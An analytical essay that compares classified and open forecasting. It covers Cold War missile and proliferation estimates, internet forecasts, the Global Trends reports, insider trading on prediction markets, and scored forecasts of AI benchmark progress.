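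Joseph Alsop, a newspaper columnist who had done much to publicise the missile gap, reported the September 1961 estimate four days after its completion. He wrote that the estimated maximum number of Soviet ICBMs had fallen from about 200 to "well under 50". He was right about the new estimate, but the main forecast had already fallen to between 50 and 100 in June. His forecasts depended on what officials leaked to him and when.

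One outsider, Thomas Lanphier of Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM, noticed that the official figures were inconsistent. In August 1958, the CIA's director told him that the Soviet Union had tested only six ICBMs. Convair had found that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use, so Lanphier reasoned that the Soviet Union could not have 100 missiles ready by 1959 or 1960 if it had run only six tests. He decided that the CIA had missed most of the tests, but the count was right and the forecast was wrong. None of these people made an independent open forecast, so we can't tell from their record whether one would have beaten the NIEs.

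### Forecasts of who would seek nuclear weapons

Forecasts of nuclear programmes also erred in both directions. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of a study by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, describes how the United States overestimated some countries' progress towards nuclear weapons and underestimated others'. Nicholas Miller's *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* covers 199 NIE judgements about countries' intentions to seek such weapons, and its percentages imply these counts.

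| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 21 | 135 |
| False alarms | 18 | 8 |
| Missed cases | 4 | 13 |
| **Total** | **43** | **156** |

The analysts raised 26 false alarms about countries seeking nuclear weapons and missed 17 cases. Most errors were false alarms in the first two years and missed cases later, a shift that resembles the common account of the missile forecasts. The analysts also became more accurate, not just less alarmed. Between the 1950s and the 1960s, the share of correct predictions rose from 44% to 84% when they predicted that a country would seek nuclear weapons, and from 64% to 88% when they predicted that it would not.

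On one way of coding the outcomes, the Brier score fell from 0.381, much worse than always saying 50%, to 0.147. For countries that the agencies had identified as intelligence targets in 1958, the score fell even more, from 0.520 to 0.065, while always forecasting the overall frequency of events in each period would have scored 0.243 and 0.230. But many of the judgements were about the same countries, so they provide less evidence than 199 independent forecasts would.

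Miller doubts that satellites caused the improvement, even though it came at about the same time as CORONA. Forecasts improved most for countries such as West Germany, Japan and Sweden, while the satellites concentrated on other nuclear programmes, including those of China, India and Israel. Forecasts for China improved, but those for Israel got worse. Analysts could see from photographs that India had a reactor, but not whether a future Indian government would decide to build a bomb. Miller argues instead that forecasts improved because analysts learned from their early mistakes.

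## Did official long-range forecasts foresee the internet and later technologies?

Satellites could find hidden Soviet missiles, but intelligence could not uncover the internet's future in the same way. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid for the network the internet grew from, but universities and contractors built that network largely in the open, and officials had no secret data on how many people would be using it thirty years later. Forecasts of the internet therefore test how well officials and outsiders think ahead when secrets can't help either group much.

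### The people who were building it

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider imagined that within 10 or 15 years a "thinking center" might combine a library with computers, and that fast lines could connect many such centres in a network. He also repeated an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. The estimate was literally true, but anyone who took 1980 as the likely date was decades too early.

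Licklider later ran ARPA's computing office. In April 1968 he and Robert Taylor, who then headed it, published *The Computer as a Communication Device*. ARPA was planning a network of 14 computers. They thought the first networks would need at least two years to reach a significant level of experimental activity, and that working systems might reach a critical size in six years if everyone joined in. The network, the ARPANET, carried its first message 18 months after the article appeared.

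They estimated that an hour of communicating through computers would cost about $16 in 1968, roughly the cost per working hour of flying from Boston to Washington for the day. The price of computing had been halving at least every two years, and by extending that trend they expected an hour of processing to fall from $5 to below 65 cents by 1974. They worried more about telephone lines, whose cost was falling slowly, and about terminals, which nobody mass-produced because there was no mass market.

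Their forecasts of how people would use the network were less even. They expected online communities based on common interests rather than location, which was right. They also expected each user to have a program that knew the user's friends and purchases and dealt with minor matters, which describes today's AI assistants fairly well. But they thought business trips would become rare, and in 2019 companies spent more than a trillion dollars on them. (They also predicted an end to unemployment, because the whole world would be busy debugging the network's software. This was presumably a joke.)

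Taylor knew when the network would start because his office was paying for it. Like the Soviet scientists who announced Sputnik, Licklider and Taylor had inside knowledge and published it. This knowledge helped them forecast the next few years but included nothing about business travel in 2019.

### What RAND's experts expected

In 1963 and 1964 RAND asked 82 experts, about half of them its own staff or consultants, to forecast up to fifty years ahead. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes the method, known as Delphi. Each of six panels answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. Panel members did not meet to debate. Between rounds they saw a summary of the group's answers and the reasons dissenters had given, and could then change their minds. For many possible events, the researchers worked out the year by which each expert thought the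 event had a 50% chance of happening, and reported the median.

| Forecast | Expected by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| World population of 4.3 billion | 1984 | About 4.8 billion |
| Automated libraries that find and copy material | 1984 | Partly: researchers could search some databases online |
| Automatic translation in general use | 1984 | No: it became common in the 2000s |
| Permanent base on the Moon | 1984 | No |
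| World population of 5.1 billion | 2000 | About 6.1 billion |
| Machines that score above 150 on IQ tests | 2000 | No |
| Power from nuclear fusion | 2000 | No |
| Newspapers sent electronically and printed at home | after 2000 | Newspapers were online by the mid-1990s |

The panels expected computers to do the work of librarians, clerks or teachers. None of their 25 main forecasts about automation involved people using computers to send each other messages, which became one of the ARPANET's main uses within a few years. Licklider and Taylor had taken part in a meeting held through a computer, and that experience probably helped them foresee this kind of communication more than any document could have.

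Simply assuming that world population would keep growing at its early-1960s rate of about 2% a year would have been more accurate than the expert panel's forecast. It would have given about 6.4 billion people in 2000, an error of 0.3 billion, compared with the panel's error of 1 billion.

Agreement among the experts was not a good sign of accuracy either. Their median date for the widespread use of drugs to change personality moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, partly because the researchers had reworded the question. *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published in 1974, recommended that institutions stop using conventional Delphi studies until someone had shown experimentally that they worked.

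Gordon and Helmer mentioned secrecy as a handicap only for the panel on future weapons, not for those on science and automation. Some members of the weapons panel knew classified details but couldn't use them, while others had no access. They thought a classified survey would presumably have produced more forecasts and more reliable dates.

### The CIA's warnings about a Soviet network

In the early 1960s, some CIA analysts thought the Soviet Union might build a national computer network first. They were concerned about cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Soviet enthusiasts wanted to run the whole economy through linked computer centres, and in 1961 the Communist Party included cybernetics in its official programme.

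In *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), the historian Slava Gerovitch recounts how the CIA set up a special branch to study Soviet cybernetics. On 15 October 1962 its head, John Ford, was briefing Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the Defense Secretary's home when news arrived of Soviet missiles in Cuba. Five days later, the White House adviser Arthur Schlesinger wrote that the Soviet Union might have "a radically new production technology" by 1970, run by self-teaching computers. He added that "we are finished" if America went on neglecting cybernetics.

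The warnings became more specific. In 1964 CIA analysts suggested that a site had been chosen for the network's Moscow headquarters and that engineers were drawing up plans for it. In 1965 they expected regional links between computer centres by 1967.

The Moscow institute responsible for the project had no building of its own, so when it received its first computer in 1967, it put the machine in a local high school. Its first network had two machines. The institute had asked the Defence Ministry to share a military network, but the ministry refused, fearing that both sides would lose their funding. According to the publisher's summary of Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation*, Soviet scientists and officials tried numerous times to build a national network between 1959 and 1989, and none of the attempts succeeded.

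The written assessments were more careful than Schlesinger's memo. *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966), a secret CIA report, judged that the Soviet Union was "still at an early stage" and that its industry could not yet produce enough good computers. But it also counted 350 computer centres that might become part of the network, up from 240 a year earlier. Gerovitch notes that such centres rarely had more than one machine and were not connected to anything. Counting them as parts of a future network was a mistake much like estimating bomber production from a factory's floor space.

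The CIA had better evidence. In another document, *Transmittal of Document*, its analysts reported that the Soviet system for handling economic data used fewer than 500 outdated computers, while the American one used about 20,000.

The warnings also drew heavily on public material. A 1964 CIA report on Soviet AI research relied mainly on open Soviet publications, and much of the 1966 report summarised journals and conferences. The classified reports were therefore based largely on what Soviet scientists wanted readers to believe, and Gerovitch argues that the analysts mistook enthusiasts' plans for government policy. Secret sources might have helped, since an informer at the Moscow institute could have told the analysts that it had no computer.

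President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, asked a panel of outside experts to look into the threat. One member, the economist Kenneth Arrow, thought Soviet economic planning by computer was no more than what American companies were already doing. Another participant, the AI researcher Herbert Simon, recalled that they had read a thick CIA report and called it "a fairy story". He added that endorsing it would have brought his own field all the money it could use. The panel reached the opposite conclusion from the agency's own evidence, which makes expertise a better explanation for the difference than access to the evidence. This episode is limited evidence, because Simon was writing decades later, the panel left no dated forecast to score, and Ford gave his warning to the White House as a private citizen, since the CIA had no official position.

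Even perfect information about Soviet plans would not have been enough to predict their outcome. Computerised planning threatened the power of officials at every level, and they delayed it until it failed. *How Not to Network a Nation*, a Times Higher Education review of Peters's book, describes the most ambitious design as complex and rigidly directed, almost the opposite of the flexible networks Western engineers were developing.

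When the CIA considered such networks for its own use, it looked to universities. The agency's *Automation for Information Control* pointed staff to two academic projects, one of which planned a computer network for sharing information, and advised them to use such work "whenever we can".

### Sceptics and enthusiasts in the 1990s

In 1995 the internet had about 16 million users, and public forecasts of its future differed widely. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer known for tracking down a hacker, wrote in Newsweek that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, and mocked the idea that people would soon buy books over the internet. Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office, predicted that the internet would collapse in 1996. Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected a billion users by 2000. The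 actual number that year was about 400 million, and it passed a billion in 2005.

All three knew the technology well, and Stoll had been online for two decades. People still quote Stoll and Metcalfe because they were so wrong, so they don't represent sceptics in general, let alone all open forecasters. Negroponte's forecast was too high by a factor of 2.5 and early by only five years, so it would have been a far better guide than Stoll's dismissal for a government planning its telephone network.

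### The Global Trends reports

The US government's best-known long-range forecasts are the *Global Trends* reports, which began in 1997. The National Intelligence Council published one every four or five years, usually timed for a new or re-elected president, and each looked 15 to 20 years ahead. The reports are public, and the council consulted academics, companies and foreign experts at length when preparing them. The second edition's subtitle described it as a dialogue with "nongovernment experts". The series therefore tests official foresight but provides very little evidence about the value of secret information.

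The table compares some of the most checkable statements with what happened. The first edition covered technology less than later editions did, so its entry is about politics.

| Edition (published) | Statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 (1997) | North Korea will be transformed and military tension on the peninsula will end | Wrong |
| 2015 (2000) | Hand-held devices could bring wireless internet access almost everywhere | Right, though hedged |
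| 2015 (2000) | Large numbers of cheap low-orbit satellites could help provide it | Wrong for 2015: they came after 2019 |
| 2015 (2000) | Many medical advances from biotechnology will stay costly and go mainly to the rich | Right |
| 2015 (2000) | The world will use over 100 million barrels of oil a day | Wrong: about 95 million |
| 2020 (2004) | Oil will supply a growing share of the world's energy | Wrong: its share fell |
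| 2020 (2004) | The internet will inspire more global movements, which may become a strong force | Too vague |
| 2025 (2008) | New energy technologies probably won't be commercially viable and widespread | Wrong for solar and wind |
| 2025 (2008) | Networks will connect everyday objects, such as furniture and food packages | Partly right: watches and doorbells, but rarely furniture |
| 2030 (2012) | The United States could become energy independent in 10–20 years | Right: a net energy exporter from 2019 |
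| 2035 (2017) | AI and automation may change industries faster than economies can adjust | Too vague |
| 2040 (2021) | There will be 64 billion connected devices by 2025 | Wrong: about 20 billion |
| 2040 (2021) | AI will benefit almost every aspect of life | Not yet due, and too vague |

A different choice of sentences would give a different tally, and choosing statements with numbers makes the reports look less accurate, because a number is easy to get wrong. Some of the errors also look less serious in context. The 2008 report named solar panels, wind and better batteries as the most likely route to a fast energy transition, even though it didn't forecast one.

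The biggest omission was AI. The 2012 edition had a long chapter on technology whose headings included robotics, self-driving vehicles, 3D printing and solar energy, but not AI. It appeared in December 2012, about two months after a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the current boom. The contest results were public, so noticing them required no secret source. Few outsiders saw their importance immediately either.

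The council has published one assessment of its own record. It commissioned an academic review of the four earlier reports for the 2012 edition and summarised the findings in the introduction. The reviewers thought the reports were usually right about the direction of change, such as China's rise, but underestimated its speed. The errors about solar and wind power fit that pattern, but the forecasts for oil and connected devices were too high. The summary contained no scores, and no one seems to have published any for the series since.

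### Scenarios or probabilities?

Much of each recent edition consists of scenarios, which are stories about several possible futures. The stated reason for using them is that predicting the world 20 years ahead is impossible, while a story can make officials think about something they would otherwise ignore. Probabilities might also give readers false confidence. Nobody can learn to be well calibrated at a range of 20 years, because the feedback arrives after most of the forecasters have retired. A reader who sees a 5% chance of disaster may also stop reading.

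Pandemics are the best argument for this approach. In one scenario from the 2017 edition, an imaginary economist looks back on a 2023 pandemic that cut travel and slowed world trade, as Covid-19 did in 2020. In *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, Paul Pillar, a former senior official on the council, cites pandemics as something the series foresaw.

But published history supports a similar warning. The world had four influenza pandemics in the century before 2017, in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in 20 years is 1 − *e*^(−0.8), or about 55%. Most would be milder than Covid-19, so the chance of one that severe was lower. An official deciding how many masks to store needs to know whether that chance is closer to 5% or 50%, and the scenario doesn't give an estimate.

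Detailed stories also tend to seem more likely than they are. If a scenario contains five independent developments, each with a 60% chance, the chance that all five happen is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, although each step sounds reasonable. Tetlock tested this in his long study of political experts. After working through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan, experts raised their probabilities for so many different outcomes that the totals far exceeded 100%.

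Michael Horowitz and Tetlock criticised *Global Trends* in Foreign Policy in 2012 for avoiding probabilities, which made it hard for the council to be wrong or to improve. Scenarios and probabilities can coexist. In 2008 the council could have kept its stories about energy and also forecast whether solar panels would cost less than a dollar per watt by the end of 2012. The price did fall below a dollar, from around four times that in 2008. If the council had given this a low probability, it would have learned within four years, in time to correct the next edition, that solar power was moving faster than it thought, although it still wouldn't have known how the world would look in 2025.

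### The end of the series

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the reports. According to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025), this was part of a reorganisation that would cut her office's staff to about 1,300, from nearly 2,000 in February. She also closed the External Research Council, and told staff that the two groups had been "hubs for injecting partisan priorities into intelligence projects".

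The group had already drafted the 2025 edition. In a fact sheet, ODNI said the group was meant to be the council's long-range forecasting arm, but claimed that it had neglected this purpose and that the draft broke professional standards to promote a political agenda. *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, from Straight Arrow News, reports that former officials gave The New York Times a different explanation: parts of the draft, especially on climate change, were awkward for an administration that supported fossil fuels. Outsiders can't judge which account is right without the draft. Neither side appears to have argued from the accuracy of earlier editions, which would have been hard to do without published scores.

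No new edition seems to have appeared by December 2026, under Gabbard or her successor, Jay Clayton. ODNI's annual threat assessment is no substitute, because it deals mainly with the year ahead. Outside organisations still look further ahead. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* presented a survey of foreign policy experts' predictions of how AI and its governance would develop by 2035. It plotted their answers on a chart of four possible worlds to show which ones they expect.

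## Do open markets pick up secret information?

Comparisons of classified and open forecasts assume that the open forecasters don't know any secrets. On a public prediction market, nobody can be sure of that. A soldier who knows the date of a raid can bet on it, and the price then reflects information that is still classified. If this happens often, a market might match an intelligence agency's accuracy partly because people with clearances trade there.

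### How one trader moves a price

The market described by Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi in *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives* used an automated trader that follows a logarithmic rule devised by the economist Robin Hanson, as did SciCast and the ICPM. Suppose such a market has a liquidity parameter *b* of 100, and a contract that pays 1 if an event happens is priced at 0.10, implying a 10% chance. A trader with better information thinks the chance is 50% and buys contracts until the price reaches 0.50.

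- Contracts bought = *b* × ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 220
- Total cost = *b* × ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 59

The trader gets back 220 if the event happens, for a profit of 161, and otherwise loses 59. If the trader's 50% estimate is right, the expected profit is about 51. Everyone else sees the market probability jump from 10% to 50% without learning who bought or why.

Pushing the price further gets expensive.

| Price moved from 10% to | Cost | Profit if the event happens |
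|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 69 |
| 50% | 59 | 161 |
| 90% | 220 | 220 |
| 99% | 450 | 229 |

A trader who moves the price from 90% to 99% risks another 230 to gain about 10 more, which makes sense only if they are at least 96% sure. Strijbis and colleagues note that traders short of cash may therefore leave unlikely events overpriced and likely ones underpriced.

Polymarket and Kalshi match buyers with sellers. A large buy order uses up the cheapest offers, and other traders may raise their prices because they can't rule out that the buyer knows something. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) cites research in which test trades moved prices, and the changes did not quickly reverse. A sudden price jump therefore doesn't prove that anyone had secret information.

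### The metal in the hydrogen bomb

Ordinary share prices can also reflect secret information. In 1954 Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, wanted to know which metal the government was using in its new hydrogen bomb. A colleague with access refused to tell him, so he looked up which companies produced the likely candidates and followed their share prices. Only shares in Lithium Corporation of America had soared. He circulated a paper that correctly named lithium, and the head of RAND told him to suppress it.

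The paper is lost, but Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed it from stock prices printed in old newspapers. The United States first tested a lithium-fuelled bomb on 1 March 1954.

| Company (metal) | Two months before the test | From the test to the end of 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corporation (lithium) | +73% | +224% |
| Beryllium Corporation (beryllium) | +10% | +49% |
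| American Smelting (thallium) | +2% | +57% |
| Metal Hydrides (thorium) | −12% | +84% |
| Dow Jones index | +5% | +36% |

Lithium Corporation's shares rose from $5.125 to $8.875 before the test and were up another 48% three weeks after it. They gained 461% over all of 1954.

Alchian remembered the shares rising to about $13 in the December before the test, but they did not reach that price until 23 March, three weeks after it. *Popular Science* had called lithium "the H Bomb metal" in 1952, so its readers could have made the same guess. Some buyers may also have heard that the company was getting large orders. Newhard found no sudden good news about lithium in the two main financial and general newspapers that would explain the rise, so leaked information is plausible but unproven.

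Alchian identified a secret that already existed. He didn't forecast whether the bomb would work, and he had only a few metals to choose from.

### The market that the Pentagon cancelled

In 2003 the Pentagon planned to use a market to draw out such information. Through DARPA, it funded the Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson helped to design. Traders would have bet on economic growth, political stability and military activity in eight Middle Eastern countries, and on how American policy would affect them.

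On 28 July two senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, attacked the project as a market in terrorism. Its website had used the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of Jordan's king as examples of possible contracts. The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day, before anyone had traded.

Critics objected to letting people profit from deaths, and feared that terrorists would bet on their own attacks or trade to mislead the government. Defenders answered that the stakes would be too small to finance anything. This is reasonable, but small stakes also give honest informants little reason to trade. The cancellation was a political decision and left no evidence of how accurate the market would have been.

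### Charges and suspicions

Private companies now offer similar bets for much larger sums. The best-known case concerns Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier who helped plan the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, he opened a Polymarket account in late December, staked about $33,034 on roughly 13 bets and made about $409,881. Fortune (2026) reported that Polymarket said it had found the trader and alerted the department. Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026) adds that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such contracts, had never before brought insider-trading charges over bets on events.

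Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. His trial was due to start on 7 December 2026, and ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026) reported that his lawyer was still disputing whether it should be held in New York. A more important dispute is whether event contracts are "swaps", a kind of financial contract that federal commodities law covers, because three of the five counts against him rely on that law. Law360's *How 'Swap' Fight Underpins Prediction Market Enforcement* describes courts around the country struggling with the question, and Tupikova's *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (2026) reports that the judge has left it for the trial.

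Bets based on company secrets have also led to charges. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that Google engineer Michele Spagnuolo used internal data to bet on markets about the company. He allegedly risked about $2.75 million in late 2025 and made about $1.2 million. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that he asked the court to dismiss the case in September 2026. The same month, Tupikova (2026) reported a case at the accounting firm KPMG in *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*.

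Bets on AI releases are tempting because many employees know the launch date in advance. Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. The dismissal was OpenAI's decision rather than a court's, and the company did not say which bets were involved.

Israeli authorities also arrested several people in February 2026 and charged two on suspicion of using classified information to bet, according to *U.S. soldier charged with suspected Polymarket insider trading over Maduro raid*, a news report reposted by Czarnik for Senate.

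In other cases, the only evidence is suspicious timing. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* found 19 bets at long odds, worth $164,292, in the hours before the US strike on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Eight accounts made $1.8 million. Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, identified six new accounts that made about $1.2 million from the strike on Iran of 28 February 2026. Kalshi was reviewing a few small winning bets on the next White House press secretary in October, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026). Some of these traders may have had secret information, but others may have guessed well or copied someone.

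In June, ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) described how the platforms have tried to curb insider trading while Congress pressures them. Besides fairness, governments have reason to stop such bets because an enemy can also watch the price.

### How much do secrets improve the prices?

The alleged insiders' trades did not bring prices close to the truth. If the figures in the indictment are right, Van Dyke paid at most about 7.5 cents on average for each dollar he collected, so prices still implied that the events were unlikely while he was buying. One of the accounts in Mitts and Ofir's study first bet on the February strike 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance.

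The public may have learned even less from Spagnuolo's largest reported bet. Fortune (2026) wrote that he staked $937,688 on the celebrity Bianca Censori *not* being the year's most searched person, at an average implied probability of about 85%. This must be the probability that she would not come first, so he was mostly betting on something that other traders already expected. Fortune's wording suggests that the market expected her to win, but his contracts would then have cost about 15 cents each and returned over $6 million, far more than his alleged profit allows.

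Late leaks also barely affect accuracy scores. Suppose a market gives an event a 10% chance for 99 days, an insider pushes the price to 50% on the 100th, and the event then happens. The average daily Brier score improves only from 0.81 to 0.804. A study that scores each market at the midpoint of its life would miss the leak.

Informed trading in a broader sense is common. Mitts and Ofir flagged more than 210,000 suspicious bets on Polymarket between February 2024 and February 2026, which won nearly 70% of the time and made $143 million in total profit, according to Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*. They usually call these trades "informed" rather than "insider" because their method also flags people who may have done better research. Some of the biggest were on the 2024 presidential election, whose result no insider could have known.

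According to *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues examined 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and found that 3.14% of them accounted for most of the movement in prices towards the correct outcome. They identified only 1,950 possible insiders, about one account in 900. Crypto.news reports that those accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times more per dollar than skilled traders did, but that their activity was too concentrated in isolated events to explain the market's overall accuracy. Most of that accuracy therefore seems to come from skill.

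Other traders can spread an insider's information by copying the insider's bets. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined 78,496 bets at long odds and flagged 152 suspicious accounts in military markets. Polymarket records trades on a public ledger, so bots and wealthy traders can follow such accounts in real time.

Insiders may also make a market worse in the long run. In the worked example, if the market had opened at 50% and other traders had pushed it down to 10%, those traders' combined loss would equal the insider's gain of 161. Dubach argues in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that people who keep losing this way leave, and that thinner trading then offsets the accuracy gained from the leak. The argument is plausible, but it needs data on whether traders do leave.

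### Are markets more accurate than polls?

Public markets are well calibrated. In July 2026 Servan-Schreiber analysed the record of Hypermind, a play-money market, and compared it with the two large platforms, Polymarket and Kalshi. The average gap between a market's price and how often the predicted events happened was 1.8 percentage points for Hypermind, 2.0 for Polymarket and 1.6 for Kalshi. However, 88% of the Kalshi markets had prices between 45% and 50%. Many of these were short-term contracts that are close to coin tosses by design, so good calibration on them is not evidence of foresight.

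Servan-Schreiber also gives Brier scores by subject. For science, technology and health, Polymarket scored 0.103 and Kalshi 0.192 on the 0-to-1 scale. These scores come from only about 28 Polymarket markets and 37 Kalshi markets, mostly on different questions, so they don't show that Polymarket is better at forecasting technology.

In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski compared Polymarket with Good Judgment's superforecasters on the same 25 interest-rate decisions. The superforecasters had a better average daily score (0.135 against 0.159, where lower is better) and were ahead on 76% of days. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective considers central bank decisions among the markets most exposed to insiders, so any leaks there were not enough for Polymarket to beat the superforecasters. However, 25 decisions is a small sample, and the superforecasters specialise in this kind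 of forecast.

In contrast, Strijbis and colleagues thought a well-run market might beat prediction polls on average, although they called the comparison far from conclusive. Their real-money market, which took 16,374 trades on 53 geopolitical questions in 2023 and 2024, was well calibrated.

All three comparisons come from people connected with one of the systems being scored. Hypermind's report found that Hypermind did at least as well as its rivals, Good Judgment's analyst found that its superforecasters did better, and the academics favoured the kind of market they had run. Each may be right about the questions it used, but an independent test would need to fix the questions and scoring in advance.

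### Why technology markets may contain few secrets

Most known insider bets are about something that is about to happen. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* reports that 87.5% of documented cases involved contracts on whether an event would occur by a deadline. Many technology questions take the same form, but their deadlines may be years away.

Traders earn less from private information when they must wait years for a contract to settle. Suppose an engineer's private information makes a breakthrough within five years 70% likely, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 60 cents. Buying gives an expected return of about 3% a year, less than a savings account that pays 4%. Even someone certain of the breakthrough should pay no more than 82 cents, unless the platform pays interest on the stake. Strijbis and colleagues limited this problem by settling their contracts within about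 eight months.

Thin trading limits the reward as well. In the market with a liquidity parameter of 100, a trader who starts from a price of 10% can make at most 230, however good the secret is. Few people would risk prison or a career for that. An uninformed bet can also move a thin market a long way, and *ForesightFlow* (2026) warns that the media often start citing prices while a market is still thin.

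Many secret programmes will never have a prediction market, because nobody can settle a bet on an answer that stays secret. Share prices avoid some of these problems. In 1953, investors could bet on lithium bombs without a contract about them, and those who expected years of government orders could profit as soon as other buyers expected them too. But a share price combines everything that affects a company, so it gives no probability or arrival date for any particular technology.

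## How well have open forecasters predicted AI progress?

Long-term prediction markets on technology attract little trading, so most scored open forecasts of AI come from tournaments and surveys. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity, including AI. The participants stopped revising their forecasts at the end of October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers.

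### Four surprises

Four of those questions were about AI's performance on tests of skill. Three covered benchmarks: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the results AI later achieved.

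| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, these probabilities have average Brier scores of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the domain experts. Both groups would have done much better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the same rapid improvement in language models drove all four results, so the errors were closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

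The groups probably differed because knowing the subject helped more than general forecasting skill. Superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on geopolitical questions, where predicting little change is usually right. The same habit leads them to underestimate AI progress when test scores double within a year.

Another possible explanation is that domain experts were less wrong about AI simply because specialists expect more from their own technology. That would also explain why they were more wrong than superforecasters on the tournament's questions about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed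 only 0.01 million. Across all the tournament's questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

Forecasters' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks, including risks from AI.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI trends, in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most had worked in AI for five years or less, if at all. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the respondents were far from typical of experts, let alone the public.

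| Test | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

(The starting scores include OpenAI's o3 model. The organisers added its results a few weeks after the survey opened, so some people worked from lower figures.)

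The median forecast was almost exactly right twice, too low twice and too high once. The biggest error was on Cybench, partly because some respondents thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher forecasts than the rest but were no more accurate.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimate was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the medians had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. The ratings depended on OpenAI's private tests and decisions, so respondents had no public trend to extend.

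### The expert panel

Since mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has been surveying more than 200 AI experts, about 60 superforecasters and some 1,400 members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the great majority of the panel's forecasts were far more conservative than AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

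Few of the panel's questions have closed, but AI has already passed some of the levels that panellists expected for the end of 2026. Most of the figures below come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd writes about AI and careers, and is a member of the panel.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
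| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming contests), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |
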